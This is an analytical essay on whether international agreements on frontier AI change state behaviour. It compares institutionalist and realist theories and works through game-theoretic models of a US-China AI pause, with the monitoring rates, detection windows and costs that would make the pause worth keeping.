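# Do international agreements on frontier AI change behaviour? Institutionalist and realist accounts

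## What the dispute is about, and what would count as an effective agreement

International agreements on frontier AI are commitments by governments, and sometimes by companies, on how they will develop, test or limit the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Governments have been meeting about them since at least November 2023, when Britain hosted a first summit on AI safety. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

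Long before anyone applied the question to AI, scholars of international relations were arguing over whether agreements of this kind change what the parties do. Institutionalists think they can change behaviour under certain conditions, while realists think they mostly cannot.

### Regimes, defection and verification

Much of the vocabulary comes from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, explicit or not, around which the parties' expectations converge in one area of their relations. An imaginary regime for AI accidents would include a principle (a shared belief that a runaway system in one country endangers the others), a norm (a duty to warn them), a rule (a three-day deadline for the warning) and a procedure (a committee that decides what counts as an accident). None of these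 would need to be legally binding. Krasner also distinguished regimes from single agreements, which are often one-off bargains that a regime makes easier to reach. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Krasner cites, would not count the restraints of the Korean War as a regime. The belligerents observed limits, such as not bombing sanctuaries, out of short-run calculation, and their conduct changed when power and interest did.

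To defect is to break an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage over the parties that keep it. Open and secret defection do different damage, which Krasner illustrates with diplomacy. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the rules that protect envoys, but because they hide what they do, they leave the principle behind those rules intact. The seizure of American diplomats in Iran attacked the principle itself. An AI agreement could fail either way, through a concealed training run or through a government's announcement that it no longer considers itself bound.

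To deal with concealed defection, the parties need monitoring, which means collecting information on conduct (declarations of data centres, counts of chips, records of training runs), and verification, which means judging from that information whether a party kept the rule. They also need time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rival AI powers, Gan (2026) cites a 1989 United States government assessment on verifying START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. The response window is the time a party has to answer a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. A government that finds evidence of cheating after the window has closed can do little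 about it.

### The dilemma

Suppose two governments are each considering whether to halt work on more capable models for some years while safety research continues. If both halt, neither loses ground to the other and the danger of an accident falls. If one halts and the other secretly continues, the second gains a lead it can use for military or economic purposes. If neither halts, they race, developing at full speed instead of pacing development so that safety work can keep up.

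Gan labels the results C, when both hold back; T, when a country advances and its rival does not answer; R, when both race; and S, when a country holds back alone. In Gan's illustrative numbers a country's payoffs are these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Advancing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, at 3.2 against 2.5 if the rival holds back and 1.0 against 0.6 if it advances. Both governments therefore advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call any situation with this order of payoffs, T above C above R above S, a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's figures rest on assumed chances of catastrophe (10 per cent if both hold back, 20 if one advances, 40 if both do) and assumed values for surviving and for controlling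 the technology. Gan concedes that no evidence guides those two values. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, so their sizes are illustrative.

The order of these payoffs is open to dispute. A government that feared a race more than it feared falling behind would put S above R, which turns the dilemma into the game of chicken. Its threat to resume development if it caught the rival cheating would then not be credible, because resuming would leave it worse off than waiting. A different problem arises if governments care only about relative gains, meaning how much more they gain than their rival. Subtracting the rival's payoff from the country's own in Gan's table gives zero both for holding back together and for racing together, so an agreement would have nothing to secure. Krasner likewise wrote that regimes cannot matter where states try only to maximise the difference between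 themselves and others, and noted, following Jervis, that few regimes exist in security affairs.

### The two accounts

Institutionalists grant that states pursue their own interests and that no authority stands above them. Krasner reads the essays of Robert Keohane and Arthur Stein as taking this position and arguing that a regime can change behaviour where states, each deciding separately, would all end up worse off than they need be, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring and shared information let the parties see who is keeping the agreement, and repeated dealings let them make future cooperation depend on present conduct. A government that does not particularly like a rule may therefore still find it worth keeping. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) starts from the observation that regimes exist in many areas of world politics, which is at least an apparent anomaly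 for realist theory.

Realists hold that agreements reflect the power and interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own. Krasner quotes Susan Strange, who called such arrangements "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or the perceived national interest shifts, and summarises Kenneth Waltz's theory that states' conduct follows from the distribution of power and changes with it. On this account, two states keep an AI agreement because each already wanted the result, or because the stronger imposed it on the weaker, and they will stop when that is no longer true. Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) directed the argument at Western policymakers who hoped to base European security on institutions after the Cold War, and Keohane and Martin's *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) replied for the institutionalists.

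The disagreement comes down to one causal link. Krasner pictured regimes as standing between power and interest on one side and conduct on the other; a realist draws the arrow from power and interest straight to conduct and leaves the regime out, or treats it as a by-product. (Krasner lists a further school, which finds a regime behind every lasting pattern of behaviour. If all regular conduct counts as a regime, though, nobody can ask whether regimes change conduct.)

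### Compliance is not effectiveness

The dispute is about effectiveness, the difference a rule makes to conduct. Counting how often states keep their agreements measures compliance, which is conduct that matches the rule. Raustiala (2000) discusses both terms in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, and an agreement can have either one without the other. If a state has no data centre large enough to train a frontier model and no plan to build one, it can promise never to train such a model and comply perfectly, but the promise changes nothing. If a state planned ten large training runs, promised to limit itself to two, and carried out four, it broke its promise but carried out six fewer runs than it had planned.

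The state without a data centre is the simplest case of the selection effect, in which parties join the agreements they would have kept anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this a general criticism of what they called the managerial school, scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes who had found that states mostly honour their treaties with hardly any enforcement. The managerial school attributed breaches to vague wording, weak administration and changed circumstances, and recommended consultation over punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance record but disputed the inference that enforcement matters little. They compared it to the reasoning of a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. He hears no more of them from orchestras that have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and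 concludes that rehearsing is useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from either the situation at signing or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the trend is steep. Gan assumes that compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop AI) doubles every six months. If the largest training runs grew that fast, a cap at four times the largest run to date would look strict against the situation at signing but would bind nobody for a year.

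Deeper agreements also increase the temptation to cheat. In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. This does not prove that treaties have no effect, but both accounts would predict a good compliance record, so that record alone cannot decide between them.

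### How much an agreement asks

AI agreements differ widely in depth, meaning how much restraint they require. Notifying others of incidents requires the least. It doesn't slow anyone's development, but it takes some administrative work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system obliging major companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Sharing test methods requires slightly more, since how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities may give a rival some idea of what it has found. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American and Chinese talks of November 2026 aimed at both.

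A country that declares its large training runs gives up some secrecy, because its rival learns where the compute is and roughly what it is for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a related measure, tracking the location of all AI chips, which would make a secret data centre much less likely. The most demanding agreement would cap or pause capabilities, so that a party gives up the advance itself. Gan's example is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

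Only promises that governments have a strong incentive to break can be used to test the two accounts against each other. Where T barely exceeds C, a government loses almost nothing by keeping its word, so institutionalists and realists both expect it to do so. The pledge of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI may be an example. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. If neither military wanted to launch a major operation without a human decision, even years of perfect compliance would not show whether the pledge had any effect.

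An agreement's effect is clearest when a party wanted to advance and could have, but held back, especially if it held back more where others could observe it. A realist can still reply that a stronger state compelled the party or that its interests had changed, so we need to know what it wanted at the time. The absence of demanding agreements is only weak evidence for realism, because institutionalists also expect none where monitoring is poor. A shallow agreement may still affect behaviour indirectly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* values early monitoring agreements partly because they keep later, more demanding ones possible.

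### Who the parties are

The United States and China matter most. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the VOA article that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Other states hold parts of the chip supply chain or host data centres, so they can affect whether restraint between the two would hold. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export rules to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

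A handful of firms train frontier AI models and know most about how it is done. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that companies compete with one another much as major powers do, and that both rivalries work against regulation. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, some open to companies. A mixed regime is an arrangement in which both states and firms make commitments or carry duties. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk-management initiatives as still voluntary.

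Institutionalist and realist accounts both start from the absence of a higher authority that could fine or inspect a great power. Firms do answer to such an authority at home, where the government can fine them, inspect them or revoke their licences. A state's promise about training runs is only as reliable as its control over the firms that carry them out, so a company may cause a breach even when its government meant to comply.

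### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can specify the conditions under which an agreement should hold, but it cannot show that those conditions exist. Formal models make the conditions exact and show which quantities matter. In Gan's model, mutual compliance can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by departing from it unilaterally. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and the model's inputs describe a hypothetical scenario. Experimenters can give monitoring to some players and not others, which removes the selection effect, but the stakes are small and the players are not governments.

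Older treaties involve real governments with a great deal to lose, but the selection effect again applies in full, and researchers can at best correct for it by asking what similar states did without the treaty. Engineers can assess whether inspectors would detect a forbidden training run. Institutionalists need detection to work for any deep agreement, but an engineering assessment can't show whether a government would act on what the inspectors found. The record of states and AI firms concerns the right parties and the right technology, but it covers only a few years and much of the relevant conduct is secret. The most informative cases in it are the few where a state or firm would have had to give something up to keep a promise.

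## The theoretical arguments: why institutions might matter and why they might not

The institutionalist case starts from realist premises. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) tries to show that realism's pessimism about cooperation does not follow from them. The realist Joseph Grieco replies in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that institutionalists misunderstand how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. The two sides share so many assumptions that their disagreement can be stated fairly precisely.

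### How rules could change conduct

Even when two governments would both gain from an agreement, no court will enforce it, so each fears that the other will take the benefits without keeping its side. Keohane called this problem a "political market failure". An institution performs some of a court's functions but cannot compel governments to comply. Mearsheimer summarises how institutions help in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, and Keohane and Martin called parts of his summary admirable, although they were arguing against him.

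Rules bring the parties together more often, so a cheater has more future cooperation to lose and its victim has more chances to retaliate. Rules also link separate issues, so a government tempted to hide a training run may hesitate if being discovered would also mean losing a tariff concession. Shared reporting makes cheaters more likely to be caught and, more importantly, gives victims enough warning to protect themselves. Finally, two governments that already have inspectors, definitions and a standing committee can reach their next agreement with less effort.

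Keohane and Martin use the Falklands War of 1982 to illustrate how institutions help states link issues. Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to impose sanctions on Argentina, which some of them found costly. Through the Community, the governments could link the sanctions to a separate dispute over budget contributions. Mearsheimer considered the case weak evidence because nobody had worried much about cheating and the deal was not difficult to reach. Keohane and Martin replied that the sanctions had caused public protests in some countries, and that the United States, which was outside the Community, gave its support only after war had broken out.

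Keohane and Martin also rejected Mearsheimer's view that institutionalist theory applies mainly to economics. Some institutionalists had given him grounds for it. Charles Lipson argued in 1984 that military agreements face the danger of "swift, decisive defection", after which the victim may have no chance to retaliate. But Robert Axelrod and Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), wanted a single framework for economics and security, and Keohane and Martin base their case on information. Realists say that a state must plan for the worst because it cannot know what others intend. Such planning is expensive, and better information would let a state do less of it.

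The argument for inspection is stronger for capabilities than for intentions. Inspectors could count a rival's chips, but as Mearsheimer points out, intentions can be benign one day and malign the next. Continued inspection would at least show when the rival began to act on a new intention, though how useful that is depends on how much time remains to respond.

### How much the future has to matter

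To state the claim about future dealings exactly, suppose two governments face the same choice round after round, with the payoffs from Gan's model of a pause: C = 2.5 when both hold back, T = 3.2 for advancing alone, R = 1.0 when both race, and S = 0.6 for holding back alone. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reflects both patience and the chance of another round. Each government holds back unless it detects a breach by the other, which it does k rounds after the breach begins, and then it races for good. Once its rival is racing, the cheater does best to keep racing too.

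A government that keeps the agreement receives C in every round, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats receives T for k rounds and R ever after, worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when C ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in each undetected round, and the bottom is what it loses per round once the rival responds. Here the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. The discount factor must therefore be at least about 0.32 if the rival sees the breach after one round, 0.68 after three rounds and 0.89 after ten. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 5.0, while cheating is worth 4.2 if it goes unseen for one round and 5.85 if it goes unseen for three.

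Downs and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their tariff example, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. If a round lasted a year, a government that patient would keep this agreement even if cheating took 22 years to discover. Ordinary impatience therefore threatens the agreement less than a leader who cares only about the next few years or a serious chance that the rounds will stop.

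Racing forever is a harsh response to cheating, and it also hurts the government that does it, which gets 1.0 a round instead of the 2.5 it could have had. Both sides would do better to resume cooperating, and a cheater who expects that will not be much deterred. The managerial school, which prefers consultation to punishment, raised the related worry that retaliation can provoke more retaliation, and that a government that retaliates can lose support it will need later.

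But the punishment can be temporary. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the cheater only has to lose as much from it as the breach could gain. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.95, one round of racing is enough to deter a breach that stays hidden for one round, while a breach hidden for ten rounds requires eight rounds of racing. Slower detection therefore requires a longer punishment, which is probably harder to threaten credibly.

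The same arithmetic explains why Downs and colleagues found deep agreements harder to sustain. If a stricter agreement raised C from 2.5 to 3.0 and T from 3.2 to 4.5, the one-round threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. This is a problem for advocates of a strict AI pause who cite the good compliance record of mild treaties, but it does not support the realist claim that institutions have no effect. Downs and colleagues think deep cooperation needs stronger enforcement, which leaves open whether institutions can help supply it.

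They also quote Abram and Antonia Chayes as saying that a high probability of discovery deters violations whether or not sanctions follow. In the repeated game, however, discovery deters only if the victim retaliates or uses the warning to make the cheater's lead less valuable. If the victim does nothing, the cheater goes on receiving T.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The argument so far assumes that each government cares only about its own result. Realists think this leaves out the most important thing, which is how that result compares with its rivals'. Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can do others some harm, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to be stronger than their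 rivals. A state offered a beneficial deal will therefore ask who gains more, since its partner may later turn a larger gain into military power.

We can add this to the repeated game by making each government's payoff its own result plus w times the difference between its result and its rival's, where w is the weight it puts on being ahead. Payoffs stay the same when both hold back or both race, because the difference is zero. But the payoff from advancing alone becomes 3.2 + 2.6w, and the one-round threshold becomes (0.7 + 2.6w)/(2.2 + 2.6w). The table gives the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement.

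| Weight on the lead | Breach seen after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| w = 1 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

These figures are illustrative, based on Gan's assumed payoffs and on weights chosen for the example. They show that a concern for relative gains makes an agreement harder to keep but does not rule it out, as Mearsheimer also claims. The threshold approaches 1, where an agreement brings no benefit, only as w grows without limit.

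An agreement that benefits the parties unequally is even harder to sustain. Suppose the pause gives one side 2.5 and its rival 3.0. If the first side gives full weight to the difference (w = 1), its one-round threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.79. Inspectors can shorten the time to discovery but cannot remove the inequality. A pause in AI might favour either side, since the leading country would keep its lead but the country behind might use the time to catch up in chips.

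Mearsheimer draws his evidence from dealings among allied industrial countries, where one would least expect such fears. Krasner (1991) found that states negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Grieco found the same in American and European talks on trade barriers, as did Michael Mastanduno in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

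These cases show that relative gains can matter, but not that states care about them because they fear attack, as the theory claims. Robert Powell (1991) objected that it is hard to connect talks between the United States and the European Community with anyone's survival. Mearsheimer agreed and offered other possible reasons for caring about relative gains, including the economic argument that governments should help their firms gain on foreign competitors. Governments that support their own AI firms could be acting out of fear of attack or for economic gain.

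Two replies address when states' concern about relative gains is strong. Duncan Snidal (1991), as Keohane and Martin report him, showed that this concern is unlikely to have much effect when the absolute gains are substantial or more than two states are involved. When there are many states, a state that refuses a deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind the others that make deals. Powell argued that relative gains matter little when war would be too damaging to be a real option. If weapons make attack ruinous, a rival can do little with a small lead.

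Mearsheimer accepted that these were serious arguments but called them realist ones, since neither Snidal nor Powell argued that institutions reduce concern about relative gains. He was right, and Keohane conceded that he had made "a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues". But Keohane and Martin point out that Mearsheimer first wrote that states "must be motivated primarily by relative gains concerns" and later allowed exceptions where defence has the advantage. This weakens the realist case too, because if the concern varies with circumstances, an institution could affect it. Keohane and Martin suggest disclosing allies' military spending and capacities, so that each ally can check that the gains even out over time.

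### Who chooses the terms

An agreement can fail because states disagree over its design, even if none of them would cheat. Imagine that Washington prefers an AI treaty based on testing models for dangerous abilities, and Beijing prefers one based on counting compute. Each values its own design at 3, the other's at 2, and no treaty at 1. Neither would gain by leaving a treaty once both had adopted it, but they might never adopt one because each could hold out for its preferred design.

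Krasner argued in 1991 that power decides such disputes, because the strongest state can act alone and leave the others to adapt. Keohane and Martin accept that this happens, but add that in complicated negotiations among many states, an institution can make one solution prominent enough for the parties to converge on it. They cite Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, who found that the European Court of Justice had done this for the European Community's internal market.

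Realists can accept that too and ask whose solution became prominent. In Mearsheimer's account, NATO was "essentially an American tool" for managing power against the Soviet Union, and the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace. Keohane and Martin reply that he also says NATO helped to prevent a third world war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that institutions have no independent effect. They argue that institutions make a difference even when the distribution of power and states' interests are the same. They also note that in 1990 Mearsheimer expected NATO to break up once the Soviet threat had gone, but by 1995 it was preparing to take in new members.

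Ruggie (1995), also answering Mearsheimer, points out that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional aims as well as wanting to manage the balance of power, and that realists opposed those institutional aims at every turn. If a powerful state wants an institution for its own sake, showing that the institution reflects the state's interests does not show that it lacks effects. The United States might dictate the terms of an AI agreement and later be bound by them against its wishes. Evidence about who wrote a rule is therefore weaker support for realism than evidence about how that state behaved once the rule became inconvenient.

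### What AI does to these arguments

The repeated-game argument assumes that there will be another round. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the goal of American and Chinese competition as a general or "superintelligent" AI that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. If that is possible, a cheater might win before the victim responds, and the threat of future racing would not deter it.

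The formula can account for this. Let p be the chance that a breach has produced a decisive lead by the time the rival discovers it, and suppose that the winner then receives T for ever. The condition becomes δᵏ(1 − p) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). If the rival discovers the breach after one round, the required discount factor rises from 0.32 to 0.42 when p is 0.25, and to 0.64 when p is 0.5. If p is above about 0.68, no amount of patience is enough. Assuming that the winner receives only T favours the agreement, since a decisive win would presumably be worth more.

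Lipson's worry about military agreements thus becomes a question of probability. Nobody knows what p is for frontier AI, but the parties' behaviour depends on what they think it is. If either government believes that a few months of undetected cheating would settle the contest, it has reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat, even if that belief is wrong. Monitoring helps more than in the ordinary game, because it both shortens the delay before a response and leaves the cheater less time to build its lead.

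A shared danger, by contrast, can make cooperation easier. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states are more likely to cooperate when mutual non-cooperation would harm them badly and exploiting the other side would gain them little. Greater fear of an AI catastrophe could affect both. If governments come to think a race more dangerous, R falls, and so does the threshold, provided R stays above S. If R drops below S, the threat to resume racing is no longer credible.

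A government's fear of its own project matters more. Suppose it believes that advancing alone would add a one-in-four chance of losing everything, beyond the danger already counted in T. T then falls from 3.2 to 2.4, below the 2.5 the government gets when both sides hold back, so it no longer wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. The agreement then only has to provide assurance that each side is holding back. But if the catastrophe would strike both countries, a weight of little more than 0.05 on the lead makes cheating attractive again. If the added chance is one in two, that takes a weight of about 0.7. A shared catastrophe can therefore change the order of the payoffs, but only if governments think it quite likely even when they alone are advancing.

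Snidal's point about numbers does little to weaken Grieco's argument in the case of AI, because two countries dominate. According to Chatham House, the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world. But this concentration also makes bargaining easier, since fewer governments have to agree. Powell's reply to Grieco depends on whether AI would make attack easier. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate limit what a rival can do with a lead in AI. If AI could find or disable those forces, even a small lead would matter. If it could not, the realist argument from survival is weaker than talk of an AI race suggests.

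Both accounts treat each state as a single actor that can deliver what it promises. Robert Putnam drops this assumption in his account of "two-level games", in which a government negotiates at home and abroad at the same time, and there is good reason to drop it for AI too. Chatham House observes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, companies make the most consequential decisions in private, while regulators depend on voluntary access and developers' self-reporting. A government may therefore be unable to give its treaty partners the information that the institutionalist argument requires. Firms also have their own C, T, R and S, so a firm may find cheating profitable when its government does not.

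### Applications to AI governance

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, come closest to the institutionalist account. They use Axelrod and Keohane's definition of anarchy as a lack of common government, and sort the obstacles to AI cooperation into two groups. First-order problems come from anarchy, under which states cannot be sure of each other's intentions or of enforcement. AI makes these problems worse because it has both civilian and military uses, and because talk of an arms race erodes trust. A Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that American export controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation.

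Second-order problems come from institutions that work badly. Mandates overlap and members disagree about priorities. Several bodies write AI standards, so companies can choose the standards that suit them. One result is principles broad enough for everyone to sign. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example, but the EU has moved to ban facial recognition technologies on fairness grounds, while China permits ethnic recognition in the name of social stability. Downs and colleagues would call the G20 agreement on fairness shallow.

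Roberts and colleagues recommend better coordination among existing bodies rather than a new central agency. They suggest the OECD as a temporary source of expert information, perhaps with a mandate from the G20. They reject an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials, though proposals to track advanced chips rest on the opposite premise. They are also encouraged by research on climate policy that found the boldest pledges to be the most credible. That seems to contradict Downs and colleagues, who expect deeper commitments to be harder to sustain. But the governments that made the boldest pledges may have been those that already wanted to cut emissions most, so the finding may only be another selection effect.

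Chatham House is more pessimistic, and much of its reasoning resembles the realist account. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and has no incentive to restrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to training processes and confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The paper concludes that neither country can politically accept an enforceable agreement at present. Its description of global discussions as at a standstill is out of date, because Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue. That dialogue has no means of enforcement, so it does not contradict the paper's conclusion about enforceable agreements.

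Some of its other arguments do not support realism. It criticises international institutions for lacking the power to constrain states, but institutionalists never claimed that they had this power. It also warns that governments no longer agree on basic facts about AI risk, and that they cannot reach an agreement without shared facts. Keohane would largely agree, and would add that one reason to build an institution is to supply those facts.

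Chatham House expects lasting AI governance to emerge perhaps only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than coordinating. Both accounts can explain that. A realist would say that the crisis had changed what the great powers wanted, and an institutionalist that it had raised the value of an arrangement they could not achieve separately. An agreement signed after an AI disaster would therefore be weak evidence for either account. Better evidence would come from how states behaved a few years later, once the fear had faded and cheating had become attractive again.

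### Where the predictions differ

Keohane and Martin admit that institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. They suggest studying cases where power or interests shifted quickly but the rules did not, and regions that faced similar shifts under different institutions. The table extends their approach to frontier AI. It applies only where the parties could gain from cooperating, since institutionalists expect institutions to have no effect elsewhere, and it uses Mearsheimer's strong form of the realist account.

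| Observation | Institutionalist account expects | Realist account expects |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring improves while power and interests stay the same | Parties keep costly promises more often | Little change in conduct that matters to security |
| Power shifts quickly while the rules stay the same | Conduct changes more slowly than power, because parties still value future dealings | Conduct follows power, and the rules lapse or the stronger side rewrites them |
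| Two similar rivalries, only one of them with a working regime | More restraint in the rivalry with the regime | About the same restraint in both |
| Cheating is easy to detect, but one party gains more from the deal | Disclosure or concessions on other subjects can save the deal | The party that gains less refuses or leaves |
| A strong state would profit from breaking a rule it helped to write | It sometimes keeps the rule at a real cost to itself | It breaks the rule or reinterprets it |
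| A party discovers a breach | It responds enough to remove the cheater's gain, and cooperation can resume | Its response depends on the cheater's strength and on the balance of power |
| A firm could gain by breaking an international commitment | It holds back more where other parties can check its conduct | It holds back only as far as its home government's rivalry with other states allows |

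## Models of an agreement between two states

In Gan's model of an AI pause, unlike the repeated game in the previous section, governments have to pay for monitoring. They also have less time to respond to a breach the longer the pause lasts. These assumptions make it possible to calculate how long a pause would remain worth keeping, but the answer depends on numbers chosen for illustration.

### The pause as a game

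In one model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it in capability consider halting work on more capable AI systems for 36 months while safety research continues. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, measured in expected findings per month, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, the monitors may discover it in time. The other government must then either restart its own programme or keep waiting.

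The payoffs are C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, as in the dilemma described earlier. Gan derives them by assuming that each country values survival at 1, sole control of the technology at a further 4, and an even chance of sole control at a further 2. Developing the technology lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that develops the technology alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe but gains sole control, so T is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The same method gives R and S.

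Each country is therefore 1.5 better off with a pause than with a race. Of this gain, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

### Deterrence and participation

A government that cheats is taking a gamble. If nobody finds out within the response window it gets T, but if the monitors find out in time its rival restarts and it gets only R. With m findings expected per month and a window of t months, the chance of escaping notice is e^(−mt). Cheating does not pay as long as

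e^(−mt)T + (1 − e^(−mt))R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/t.

With the payoffs above, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so deterrence requires at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate the monitors would take about 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and they would have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough because a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5, exactly what the government gets by complying. (The 32 per cent is the same fraction, (T − C)/(T − R), that set the minimum discount factor in the repeated game.)

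Each country will also accept monitoring only if it costs less than C − R, the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Gan sets the cost at 27 times the number of findings a month, so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 a month. At the start, deterrence costs each country 0.86 and leaves a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

Deterring a breach is much easier than stopping one under way. If the follower cheats anyway, because it has misjudged the odds or values the lead more than its rival supposed, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would require about 0.19 findings a month, at a cost of 5.2 to each country, more than three times what the pause is worth. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, they would catch only 49 per cent of attempts in time. A government might reasonably refuse to rely on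 those odds for its security, even if the incentives work well on average.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, it contributes less as the gap narrows. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

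During a pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries go on installing chips. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so research capacity doubles every year while compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins in month 24 therefore has four times the research capacity of one that begins on the first day, and it needs only 5.74 months to catch up. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, the pause requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth.

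| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls to 1.0, the value of racing, at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, monitors could still deter a breach, but neither government would want to pay them. An inspection standard that works at the start of a pause can also become useless later. If the treaty promised to detect any breach within a year, inspectors who found a month-12 breach in month 22 would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found it.

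Changes to the terms or the technology move the date considerably.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

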